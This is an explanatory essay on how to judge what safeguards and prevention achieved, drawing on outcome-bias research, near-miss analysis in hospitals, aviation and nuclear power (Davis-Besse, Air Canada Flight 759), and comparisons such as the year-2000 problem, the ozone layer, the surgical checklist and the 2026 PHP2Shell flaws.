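In an invented example, engineers think there is a 50% chance that a sea wall is sound. A sound wall floods in 1% of severe storms and a weak one in 40%, so the chance of a flood in the next severe storm is 20.5%. The storm comes and the wall holds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the wall is sound becomes:

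(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 62%

The chance of a flood in the next severe storm falls to about 16%. The engineers are right to feel safer, even though the wall may have held by luck.

People judging the wall would usually know more than that the town stayed dry, and the details can matter more than the outcome. Suppose a severe storm leaves a sound wall undamaged 97% of the time and cracked but standing 2% of the time. It leaves a weak wall undamaged 30% of the time and cracked but standing another 30%.

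| What the engineers learn | Chance of this if the wall is sound | Chance of this if it is weak | Probability that it is sound | Flood risk in the next severe storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 50% | 20.5% |
| The wall held | 99% | 60% | 62% | 16% |
| It held undamaged | 97% | 30% | 76% | 10% |
| It held but cracked | 2% | 30% | 6% | 38% |
| The storm turned away at sea | Same for both | Same for both | 50% | 20.5% |

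If the storm turned away at sea, the wall played no part in the town's escape, so the engineers should not change their estimate. Anyone who feels safer about the wall is making the error that Dillon and Tinsley describe. If the engineers know only that the storm had an even chance of missing the town, they should adjust their estimate of the flood risk slightly, to about 18%. If the wall cracked but the town stayed dry, they should nearly double their original estimate. Feynman made this point about the shuttle's eroded seals.

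The update should also be close to zero when the odds are already well established. In Baron and Hershey's example, drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck can teach someone its proportion of red cards, but drawing with replacement from an ordinary deck teaches them nothing, because they already know the proportion. If a town has flooded in 20 of 100 severe storms, three more storms without a flood lower the observed rate only from 20% to 19.4%. If it has flooded in one of five storms, the same three storms lower the rate from 20% to 12.5%.

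Whether Dillon and Tinsley's participants made a mistake depends on how firmly they should have believed the failure data. If the data seemed thin, reading about earlier near misses gave them a fair reason to take more risk. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation. Their main evidence against it is that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, which proper updating would have lowered. This evidence isn't decisive, since a participant asked for a probability may repeat the figure from the screen while privately doubting it.

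The 2012 experiments and the heart operation case give the strongest evidence of a real bias. In the experiments, changing the description of a near miss added no evidence about the hazard, so it would not lead a rational person to take more precautions. In the heart case, the physician had already made the decision and everyone knew the odds, so the outcome could not have been evidence about the decision or the odds.

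### Professionals and real hazards

All of these experiments were short. Players in Liang and colleagues' game lost points rather than homes, and the participants who rated physicians and project managers would never have to work with them. Participants in the simulations took risks alone, whereas a company's decision passes through engineers, managers and lawyers. Any of them might object, but they might also all feel the same relief after a lucky escape.

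Professionals show outcome bias outside the laboratory. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, the economists Lefgren, Platt and Price studied basketball coaches, who had experience, regular feedback and strong reasons to get it right. According to Aiyer and colleagues' summary, coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reports research suggesting that outcome bias also affects what pilots learn from close calls. Experience may help, since Aiyer and colleagues also mention a medical study in which outcome bias was weaker among senior staff.

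The evidence on organisations is more encouraging. Dillon and Tinsley later joined Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University in studying airlines' safety records. They found that airlines learn from close calls but still have room to improve, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). The researchers had reason to expect worse, because apparent success can make managers complacent, so that they turn existing practices into routines and stop looking for improvements. This can happen without anyone feeling particularly safe, so an experiment on felt risk would not detect it.

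The airline result does not refute the laboratory work, partly because the two use different definitions. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines an incident as any occurrence, other than an accident, that affected or could have affected safety. This includes events that a safeguard stopped as well as those that ended safely by luck. An airline could therefore learn well from its incidents overall and still overlook the lucky ones.

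A natural test came in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran followed. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes how Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter examined evacuation behaviour in the two storms. They looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because the last one was a false alarm, and did not find one. Losing trust in warnings is not quite the same as feeling safer after an escape, but either would have made people less likely to leave. Dillon now writes that a close call might or might not make people more likely to prepare for the next one, depending partly on the nature of the near miss.

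Even when people recognise how close a disaster came, they may not tell their organisation. The blog post *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* describes a study of whether hospital staff would report near misses. Whether staff felt safe to speak up mattered a great deal when the patient had nearly come to harm, but hardly at all when the event was far from harming the patient. Frightened staff are therefore most likely to keep quiet about the near misses that should worry a hospital most.

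## Incident reports: aviation, medicine and nuclear power

Even when staff report a near miss, the report may not show what prevented the harm. Hospital researchers have tried to identify who or what caught an error. Analysts in aviation and nuclear power more often estimate how much protection was left. Those estimates can show how close an event came to disaster without crediting any particular safeguard.

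### Who caught the error

In 1992 Tjerk van der Schaaf, a safety researcher in the Netherlands, set out a model of near misses that he and his colleagues later applied in hospitals. A technical, human or organisational failure creates a dangerous situation. If the planned defences don't contain it, someone may still notice and correct the problem, which makes the event a near miss. Otherwise the event becomes an accident.

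An analyst using the model reconstructs the event in that order and asks which checks the error got past, who or what detected it, and how it was corrected. In an invented example, a doctor orders ten times the intended dose of a drug. The ordering software has no dose limit for that drug, and a busy pharmacist approves the order. A nurse wonders why she needs so many ampoules, phones the pharmacy and gets the order changed. The analyst would record that the nurse caught the error by improvising, since no procedure required her to check the number of ampoules.

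For *Error recovery in a hospital pharmacy* (2006), Kanse, van der Schaaf and colleagues collected confidential reports of 31 near misses and interviewed the staff. They concluded that extra checks were worthwhile, but that staff also needed support for improvised recoveries because procedures did not cover every problem.

*If only…*, by Habraken and van der Schaaf, examines failed, missed and absent opportunities to recover from medication errors. Hospitals need studies of these failures as well as studies of successful recoveries. If researchers look only at errors that nurses caught, they can't tell how many similar errors nurses missed, so they can't distinguish a check that catches one error in ten from one that catches nine.

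Of the three methods, this one is best at identifying which safeguard acted, but it can't show whether that safeguard was necessary. Without it, a colleague might have questioned the dose at the bedside, or the patient might have tolerated it. The result also depends on what hospitals count as a near miss. Some definitions include errors that were harmless only by chance, which involve no recovery to study. In *Defining near misses*, Kessels-Habraken, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2010) wanted near-miss reports to show how people handle errors successfully. They proposed two definitions and thought the better choice might depend on the organisation.

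### How much protection was left

Woodier (2023), in *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, observes that improvements in patient safety have not matched those in other safety-critical industries. Aviation is the usual comparison. Many of its analysts score events with a method called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS), which a working group of aviation safety professionals developed. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) describes the part of the method that deals with past events:

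1. The analyst supposes that the event had escalated into an accident and picks the most credible outcome, which may be milder than the worst imaginable one.
2. The analyst judges how effective the remaining barriers were between the event and that accident.
3. A four-by-four matrix turns the two answers into a score, from 1 for a benign event to 2,500 for the most dangerous. A high score may call for urgent action.

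Training slides from ICAO (2021) tell analysts to focus on the barriers that kept the event from reaching the imagined outcome. That is close to asking which safeguard worked. But the score grades the barriers only as a group, so an event stopped by an alert pilot can get the same number as one stopped by an automatic warning. Airlines can also add up the scores to track their risk over time. Because the scale is exponential, one event scored at 2,500 counts as much as 2,500 benign ones, so a single doubtful judgement can dominate a year's total.

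In nuclear power, analysts give each event a probability instead of a grade. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, began its accident sequence precursor programme in 1979. Its staff read reports from plants and inspectors to find events that could have led to severe damage to a reactor core if other things had also failed. For each event, they adjust a risk model of the plant to include whatever had failed or weakened, and leave most other equipment at its usual chance of failing. They use the model to calculate the conditional probability of core damage. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

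### Davis-Besse, 2002

In February 2002 an inspection at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found cracks in three of the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking coolant had eaten a cavity through the steel around one of them. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the reactor's pressure over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The plant's owner concluded that the nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years.

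Later that year, the owner reported two more faults. After a large leak, emergency pumps have to draw water from a sump at the bottom of the reactor building and send it back through the core. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have blocked the sump's screen, disabling both independent emergency cooling systems at once (a common-cause failure). Debris in the water could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps because of a flaw in their original design.

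The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added probability of core damage over one year at 6 in 1,000. Most of it came from one sequence, in which the weakened lid gave way and caused a large leak:

- At the hourly rate in the model, the chance of a large leak during the year was about 2.6%.
- If that happened, there was a 20% chance that the sump would block and an 80% chance that cooling would then fail.
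- There was also a 1% chance that operators would fail to start recirculating the water.

0.026 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0044

The analysts also ran the model with only some of the faults present:

| Faults included | Added chance of core damage in the year, per million |
|---|---|
| Sump only | 1 |
| Pumps only | 3 |
| Lid only | 600 |
| Lid and pumps | 2,000 |
| Lid and sump | 5,000 |
| Lid, sump and pumps | 6,000 |

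Assessed separately, the three faults add up to 604 per million, about a tenth of their combined effect. The sump and pump faults hardly mattered while a large leak was very unlikely, but the corroded lid made such a leak thousands of times more likely. An inspector who assessed only the sump would have had good reason to call its fault minor.

The figures depend on a model, for which experts had to estimate how large the cavity had been a year earlier and how fast it grew. Other assumptions about leaks gave results from 3 to 30 in 1,000. Even the low figure is above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the NRC could be confident of the classification even though the exact number was uncertain.

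The history of the sump estimate is more worrying. A major study in 1975 put the chance that debris would plug a sump at one in a million, and from 1989 the standard figure for sump failure was 5 in 100,000. The 2005 analysis used a 20% chance of sump failure in a large leak at Davis-Besse, 4,000 times the 1989 figure. Risk models had used the low figures for decades, and years of safe operation could not show that they were wrong because a sump isn't needed until there is a serious leak.

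The analysts were stricter about improvised rescues. Operators might have responded to the blocked sump by refilling the main water tank from other tanks, using a procedure written for a different kind of accident. The NRC gave this no credit because no training or analysis supported it. This rule makes sense for judging how safe a plant was, but the nurse who noticed the ampoules would get no credit under it.

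The calculation also doesn't assign credit for the safe outcome to the lining, which held, or to the inspection, which came in time. The 6 in 1,000 measures only how much danger the plant was in. The method measures danger better than anything available for the false alarms at NORAD, and the NRC has applied it consistently enough to compare events. One NRC review counted 149 precursors in a decade, and according to the agency, Davis-Besse was still the most recent significant one.

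### Air Canada 759

The near miss involving Air Canada Flight 759 was recorded in unusually precise detail. Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, the Airbus A320 was approaching San Francisco with 140 people aboard, and the controller had cleared it to land on runway 28R. The airport had closed the parallel runway, 28L, and switched off its lights. The pilots did not remember this and expected to see two lit runways, so they aimed for the right-hand strip of lights, which was a taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off.

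The FAA, the US aviation regulator, at first credited the controller. Calfas (2017) quoted its statement: "An air traffic controller sent the Air Canada jet around." A go-around means breaking off a landing and climbing away. The order of events in the NTSB's final report, which the Flight Safety Foundation summarised, does not support that statement:

| Time | Height of the jet | What happened |
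|---|---|---|
| 23:55:45 | 300 ft | The crew said they saw lights on the runway and asked whether they could land |
| 23:55:52 | | The controller replied that nobody else was on runway 28R |
| Seconds later | 150 ft | The captain of the first waiting airliner asked by radio, "Where is that guy going?" |
| 23:56:03 | 100 ft | The jet passed over him, and he said it was on the taxiway; at about this time the second airliner's crew switched on their lights |
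| 23:56:05 | | The Air Canada crew increased thrust to climb |
| 23:56:07 | | The controller ordered a go-around |

The jet sank to about 60 feet above the ground as it passed over the second airliner, then began to climb. The crew acted two seconds before the controller spoke, so his instruction cannot have prompted them. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, also reported that the order had apparently come too late to start the manoeuvre.

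The controller might still have been an effective backup. An uninvolved pilot who reconstructed the approach estimated that the jet would have hit the third airliner if its crew had waited another five seconds. If that is right, the controller's instruction could have prevented the collision if the crew had reacted within about three seconds. That margin is too small for a rough estimate to show whether the crew's own decision passes the but-for test.

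It is also unclear how much the waiting crews contributed. Keith Freeberg, the United Airlines captain of the first airliner, made two remarks on the tower frequency before the Air Canada pilots increased thrust. They could hear that frequency, but they did not credit him. The Air Canada captain told investigators that "things were not adding up", and the first officer said he had called for a go-around because he could not make sense of what he saw. Both said they had never seen the aircraft on the taxiway. Their lights might still have helped by making the taxiway look less like a runway, though this is a guess.

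KQED credits Freeberg's warning with prompting the controller's order. The controller told investigators that the jet had looked "extremely strange" just before landing. Both the warning and the jet's appearance could have prompted the late order.

The pilots' memories are weak evidence on these points. About a week after the flight, the captain said he had seen the notice about the closed runway. Several weeks later, he added that he and the first officer had discussed it before leaving Toronto. He may have remembered more by then, or reconstructed the conversation from what he had since learned.

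The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and the aircraft went on flying, so the recording was overwritten before Air Canada's managers understood how serious the event was. The aviation magazine Airways lists a 46-hour delay in notifying the authorities. Without the recording, according to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), investigators had no direct evidence of how the crew made decisions, worked together and perceived their surroundings.

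The flight data recorder showed, to the second, how the pilots moved the throttles. The missing voice recording might have shown why. If one of them had exclaimed at Freeberg's first remark, there would be a strong case for crediting his warning. If the first officer had called for a go-around before Freeberg spoke, there would be almost no case for it. The recording might also have been inconclusive, since a pilot can react to a warning without commenting on it.

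The loss led the NTSB to recommend 25-hour recorders, which the FAA now requires in newly built airliners. By January 2024, the NTSB had counted at least 14 more investigations since 2018 that were hampered by overwritten recordings. A 25-hour recorder might still not be enough in a case like this one, where the delay was 46 hours. Recorders run whenever the aircraft has power, so the recording would survive only if the aircraft had been switched off for much of that time.

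Investigators were much better at finding the safeguards that failed. The notice about the runway was easy to overlook. Air Canada's procedure required the crew to tune in the runway's instrument landing signal as a backup, but the first officer missed that step, and this was the only approach in the airline's A320 database where pilots had to do this by hand. The airport also had a surface radar display that should have helped the controller notice such errors, but the jet was too far off course to appear on it for about 12 seconds, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Flight missed taxiway touchdown by 59 feet* (2017).

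The NTSB's chairman said the event "could very easily have had a catastrophic outcome", according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident*. All seven of the board's recommendations were about safeguards that had failed or did not yet exist. But the FAA drew a lesson from what had worked, advising pilots in a safety alert the next month to be ready to go around and to do it early, particularly when they are confused.

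### Whether analysts agree

The record of Flight 759 is unusually good, yet it supports several accounts of who prevented the collision. Analysts working from a short written report are likely to disagree more. ICAO's *Overview of SRM methods and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026) warns that different users of any risk method "will inevitably reach different conclusions", and that unanimous agreement should probably raise suspicions of groupthink. These are the views of experienced practitioners, not measurements of how often analysts disagree.

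ICAO's guidance on ARMS is more optimistic. It argues that scoring a past event removes much of the guesswork, because nobody has to estimate how likely the event was. But the analyst still has to judge how effective the remaining barriers were, which was the hardest part of the San Francisco case. One analyst could treat the go-around as a barrier that worked as intended, while another could say the crew escaped mainly by luck because they never saw the aircraft below them. Their scores could be far apart even though both imagined the same collision. The guidance also notes that nobody has reviewed the ARMS process since 2010 and that the ARMS working group no longer meets.

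Hospitals usually investigate serious events by root cause analysis, in which a team reconstructs what happened and works back to the underlying causes. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) argues that the name encourages teams to look for a single cause, and that many investigations are of doubtful quality. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 of these analyses from one American medical centre and found that the most common remedy was training and that the same types of event kept happening. That is a poor sign, but the teams may have identified the right causes and chosen weak remedies.

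Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) suggested why investigators might agree and still be wrong. They examined eight accident investigation manuals, all of which assumed that causes follow one another in a fairly orderly chain. They argued that investigators find the kinds of causes their manual tells them to look for, and then fix what they have found, a principle they called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". However, they did not give the same accident to teams with different manuals, so the principle is a well-supported suspicion rather than an experimental result.

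An example in ICAO's 2026 overview comes closer to such a test. An aircraft manufacturer used two approaches to find the safety requirements for a new smoke control system. Existing rules and standard processes covered 19 of the 43 requirements. Another 16 came only from a systems approach, which looks at how parts interact as well as how each one fails. Engineers would normally have found the remaining eight later in development. This was a design study at a single company, but it shows that the choice of method can determine more than a third of what analysts find.

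The same thing can happen when investigators look for safeguards. Someone filling in a form with a box for "barrier that stopped the event" will probably name one barrier. If the form also had a box for what else would have stopped it, they might add the controller in San Francisco or a second nurse on the ward.

### Events that nobody reports

Analysts can study only the events that people report. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' incident reporting systems had missed 86% of the events that harmed patients, partly because staff misunderstood which events counted as harm. Staff may report near misses even less often, because errors that do no harm are easier to overlook.

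Reporting rules can also leave out serious events. Flight 759 nearly landed on a taxiway, but American rules at the time did not require notifying the NTSB about it, because they covered actual taxiway landings and not near-landings.

The missing reports distort credit because some safeguards work more noticeably than others. A pilot who breaks off a landing at 60 feet will remember it, and so will everyone on the taxiway. If ordering software rejects an impossible dose, the doctor may type a new number and carry on. Near-miss reports will therefore tend to overrepresent last-minute rescues by people relative to routine interventions by machines and procedures. AI companies' incident records are likewise limited to what someone or something detected.

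Some dangers produce no event to report. The unsuitable paint at Davis-Besse and the flaw in its pumps had been there since the plant was built. People found them because they were examining a damaged plant, while the reactor had no fuel in it.

### Studying ordinary success

Erik Hollnagel, one of the three researchers who examined the manuals, has argued for a larger change. He points out that if something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, investigators study that one case and ignore the 9,999 that went right. He calls this usual approach Safety-I and proposes an alternative, Safety-II, the study of how everyday work succeeds. His main claim is that success and failure come from the same source. People constantly adjust to time pressure, missing information and awkward equipment, and these adjustments nearly always help but occasionally combine badly. An investigator who sees only the bad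 combinations will wrongly conclude that the adjustments themselves are dangerous.

This argument applies when investigators credit a crew for questioning the lights on a runway. To know whether the question helped, they need to know how often crews ask it on flights where nothing is wrong, and how often crews in trouble fail to ask it. Incident reports contain neither figure. They also can't provide the share of events that end safely with a safeguard and the share that end safely without it, both of which Tian and Pearl's formulas require.

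Hollnagel also developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method for this kind of study. Analysts map the tasks in a system as people actually perform them and examine how variations in one task affect the others. In its overview, ICAO credits the method with revealing how the work people do differs from what managers imagine. ICAO also notes that analysts need detailed information about the system before they start, and that small organisations may struggle to put in the effort required.

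The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that Hollnagel's description of Safety-I is a caricature, because engineers in fields such as aviation have long analysed systems before anything goes wrong rather than merely reacting to accidents. She is right about the best engineering practice, but Hollnagel's description fits incident reporting better, since a reporting system is designed to collect failures.

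A more serious problem is that an ordinary success may be luck. The shuttle flights that returned with eroded seals counted as successes, and a researcher who studied them for good practice could have picked up the managers' near-miss bias. Deciding which successes were sound requires an independent idea of the danger, which often comes from studying failures. The two approaches are more useful together than Hollnagel's labels suggest.

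For example, four minutes before Flight 759's near-collision, a Boeing 737 landed on runway 28R. Its pilots also noticed that the taxiway lights looked like a runway, but they were following lateral navigation guidance, which the first officer said "mitigated the confusion". Investigators would probably never have heard about his flight if the near-collision had not followed. His account is better evidence that guidance helps than anything the Air Canada pilots could say, because they had not tuned theirs in.

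One flight isn't enough to measure what guidance contributes. Investigators would need to know how many crews approached with the left-hand runway dark, how many of them used guidance, and how many in each group drifted towards the taxiway. Airlines already monitor flight data from routine operations, so they could supply at least some of these numbers without waiting for another near miss.

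## Comparisons: what happened where less was done

The most direct way to estimate what prevention achieved is to compare outcomes with and without the safeguard. An investigator looks for places or times that lacked it, or simulates a world without it, and sees how much more harm occurs there. Airlines, for example, could count how many crews drifted towards the taxiway with and without guidance.

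Comparing groups works best under three conditions. The groups must differ in how well they are protected. There must be no spillover, which happens when protecting one group changes the other's risk. And someone must measure the hazard itself, because an unprotected group that comes to no harm may never have been in danger.

Spillover can hide most of a safeguard's effect. Suppose a repair cuts the share of firms whose computers fail from 10% to 1%. If the firms that made the repair share their work, and only 2% of the other firms fail as a result, the two groups differ by one failure per 100 firms, even though the repair prevented nine per 100 among the firms that made it.

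### The year-2000 problem

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so people feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would treat the year as 1900. The Conversation reports estimates that the world spent about US$300 billion on preparation. John Quiggin's *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, gives A$12 billion for Australia and hundreds of billions for the United States alone. In November 1999, the US Commerce Department estimated the US cost at about $100 billion. So even the cost is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

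The faults were real. Nathan Williams worked for a firm that audited such code. In a comment on Quiggin's blog post *The misallocation of scepticism* (John Q, 2006), he recalled seeing about 10,000 separate date bugs in eight months. Most would not have crashed a computer, and many came from earlier repairs. One quick repair was to treat two-digit years below some cut-off as belonging to the 2000s, and two programmers working on the same system might choose different cut-offs. Williams concluded that the date bugs were "just noise" among companies' other bugs. A software engineer who commented on the later post disagreed, saying his team had found faults that would have affected a pathology service with millions of patients.

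Few serious failures followed. A ground station for American spy satellites could not process their data for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May.

Before 2000, the Australian economist Quiggin argued that most organisations should "fix on failure", dealing with faults as they appeared, and prepare in advance only where exact dates were critical. The consultancy Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would occur before 2000. As 1999 passed without serious incidents, Quiggin and a few others predicted that nothing much would happen even in firms and countries that had done little. Governments expected the opposite and issued travel warnings for countries such as Italy and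 Russia. Quiggin and the others were right, and because they made their prediction in advance, hindsight bias can't explain their confidence.

The reply is that other people's work protected the unprepared. The Conversation accepts that South Korea, Russia and many small businesses did little, but points out that software companies distributed their patches worldwide. Quiggin reports that supporters of the repairs called this protection a form of herd immunity.

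That is a good explanation for a small shop running a standard accounting package. It doesn't explain why programs written by a ministry's own staff kept working, since nobody abroad could have repaired them. It also fails for date faults built into hardware, which both sides agree could usually be fixed only by replacing the device. So if old controllers in Russian factories kept working without being replaced, patches made in California were not the reason.

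Even these organisations could have benefited from a less obvious kind of spillover. A commenter on the 2006 post argued that fixing on failure would have been slow and expensive if many systems had failed together, because everyone would have needed the same scarce programmers. Since most large organisations had prepared, anyone whose system did fail in January 2000 could easily hire help. Fixing on failure may therefore have worked only because most organisations didn't rely on it.

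There were also differences in exposure. An Indian commenter noted that his country had no trouble with computers it did not have. A fair test would have compared similar systems within one country:

| Type of software | Repaired or replaced in advance | Left alone by its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Standard packages that received patches | Few failures expected | Few failures expected on either view |
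| Programs written in house | Few failures expected | Many serious failures if the repairs mattered, few if Quiggin was right |

The two arguments differ only in the bottom right-hand cell. To fill it in, researchers would have needed a sample of organisations, a record of what each had done to each system, and a count of failures in the following months, with the time and money spent fixing each one. They would also have had to look for silent errors like the one in Sheffield, which went unfixed because nobody had noticed it.

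They could also have measured the hazard directly by copying an unrepaired system and setting its clock to the end of 1999 to see what happened. Many organisations ran such tests on their own systems, but nobody pooled the results from a representative sample. According to Quiggin, there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was or whether the spending was worthwhile. He says the Australian Senate concluded in only five pages that the country's money had been well spent. A 30-page American report also claimed success, but accepted that fixing systems only after they failed had been right for small businesses. That division is probably about right, because the reasonable claims to have averted expensive failures come from large organisations with many interconnected systems, not from people who checked microwave ovens.

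### The ozone layer

No country could serve as a comparison for efforts to protect the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, spread through the whole atmosphere wherever anyone releases them. A country that ignored the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited them, would have had the same ozone layer as its neighbours.

Scientists have instead compared the real world with a simulated "world avoided". *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) models the atmosphere's chemistry and circulation with emissions growing by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Skin-burning ultraviolet radiation in the northern mid-latitude summer more than doubled by about 2060.

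In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) simulated past years with their real weather, changing only the amount of chlorine and bromine to what it would have been without the treaty. In the model, the extra chlorine produced an Arctic ozone hole in the unusually cold winter of 2011, and by 2013 the Antarctic hole was 40% larger than the real one. This comes close to applying the but-for test to a particular winter.

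These results deserve more trust than a guess about computers in 2000 because scientists had tested the chemistry against measurements, including some that proved earlier models wrong. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, but their models did not predict the ozone hole that British researchers reported over Antarctica in 1985. The models lacked reactions that take place on the surfaces of icy clouds, so a simulation run in 1984 would have understated the danger. In 1987 researchers sent aircraft into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, a product of those reactions, rose. The later models include these reactions.

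Monitoring stations also measure CFCs in the air, so nobody has to rely on what governments report. They showed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose by about a quarter after 2012, and researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China.

The physics supports giving credit to the fall in emissions, but it is much weaker evidence of how far the treaty caused that fall. Growth of 3% a year is an assumption about companies and governments, some of which might have acted without a treaty. The United States had already banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Even with slower growth, the world would still have lost more ozone than it did. People who say the ozone hole was never much of a threat have to explain what is wrong with the chemistry. The year-2000 problem had no equivalent theory to test, because no equation connects a two-digit date to a power cut.

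### The surgical checklist

Hospitals can count deaths, so the World Health Organization's surgical checklist should be an easier case. Its 19 items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same comparison for 101 hospitals after the province began to require public reporting of checklist use.

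| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Death rate before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Death rate after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complication rate before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complication rate after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

The Ontario rates are adjusted for differences between patients, and neither change was statistically significant. The two studies conflict less than their headlines did. In Ontario, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That rules out a fall close to the near-halving reported in 2009, but is consistent with a useful benefit. If the whole fall of 0.06 percentage points was real and due to the checklist, it prevented about 64 deaths in the three months the researchers followed. The near-halving in the eight hospitals amounts to roughly 28 fewer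 deaths.

Part of the difference comes from how safe the hospitals already were. In the 2009 study, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four lower-income hospitals and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four high-income ones, where the drop could easily have been due to chance. Ontario's hospitals resemble the high-income group, and their surgeons may already have been doing much of what the list required.

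In *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested another explanation. He thought many teams were probably not really using the list. Hospitals reported near-perfect compliance, but a surgical team can tick a form without changing how its members talk to each other, which takes training and time. The hospitals in Haynes and colleagues' 2009 study had volunteered and trained their staff. If Leape is right, the Ontario study measured the effect of requiring hospitals to report checklist use, while the 2009 study measured the effect of introducing the checklist with training and support.

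That explanation would be more convincing if the 2009 result were secure. The study had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so any other improvement during those months would have been credited to the checklist, including any that came from staff knowing that researchers were watching. The fall in deaths is also surprisingly large, given that the share of patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose only from 34% to 57%. It is hard to see how those steps alone could nearly halve deaths, so either the checklist worked mostly through better teamwork or something else contributed.

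Later researchers used stronger comparisons. In two Norwegian hospitals, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the list to surgical specialties in random order, so some had it while others did not. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that change was not statistically significant. Nurses who moved between specialties could have carried new habits with them, which would make the list look less effective than it was. In South Carolina, mortality fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years in hospitals that completed a checklist programme, while it rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the others. Hospitals chose whether to take part, however, and well-run hospitals are more likely to join and to finish. The checklist probably prevents complications when teams use it properly, but its effect on deaths is less certain and probably smaller than it appeared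 in 2009.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The year-2000 argument came up again in a new form in October 2026. A large share of the world's websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October its developers released patches for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server. Details had leaked beforehand, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October. The web security company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts by the day after the release, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

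*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and the announcement of Censys' *PHP2Shell* briefing mentions that government agencies across Europe took their websites offline too. The expected wave of break-ins did not come. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction to flaws that AI had discovered.

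*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) gives two companies' counts of break-ins from late October. One company had seen at least six successful attacks, and the other had found 24 compromised firewalls from a target list of 240. The question is why attacks succeeded on dozens of machines and not on hundreds of thousands.

Patches are a poor explanation, because so many servers had none. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a scan from the day before the release that found 4.4 million PHP services on the internet. Of those with a readable version, 79% ran a branch that PHP no longer supported. Not all of these were vulnerable, since OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists versions 5.4 to 8.5.11 as affected, and at least 600,000 of the unsupported services ran something older. Up to 2.9 million services, about two thirds of those with a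 known version, were therefore probably exposed and would get no official fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* confirms that branches 8.1 and older received none.

Some owners could use unofficial patches or move to a newer branch, but most probably did not do so within a week. These servers are the kind of less-protected group that year-2000 researchers never properly studied. If patching had prevented mass exploitation, attackers should have broken into these servers in huge numbers, but nobody reported that they had.

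The attackers' difficulties explain more. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), published five days after the release, found that no public exploit worked reliably on a default PHP setup. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, told reporters that the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote that "we lucked out" because the flaws were so tricky to exploit.

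Some of this was restraint rather than luck. Sanabria also noted that two security firms, Calif and Trail of Bits, apparently had working exploits and had not released them. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the head of Trail of Bits described his company's exploit as effective against ordinary production servers. So the flaws were hard for most attackers to exploit partly because those who had worked out how kept quiet, a safeguard that protected patched and unpatched servers alike.

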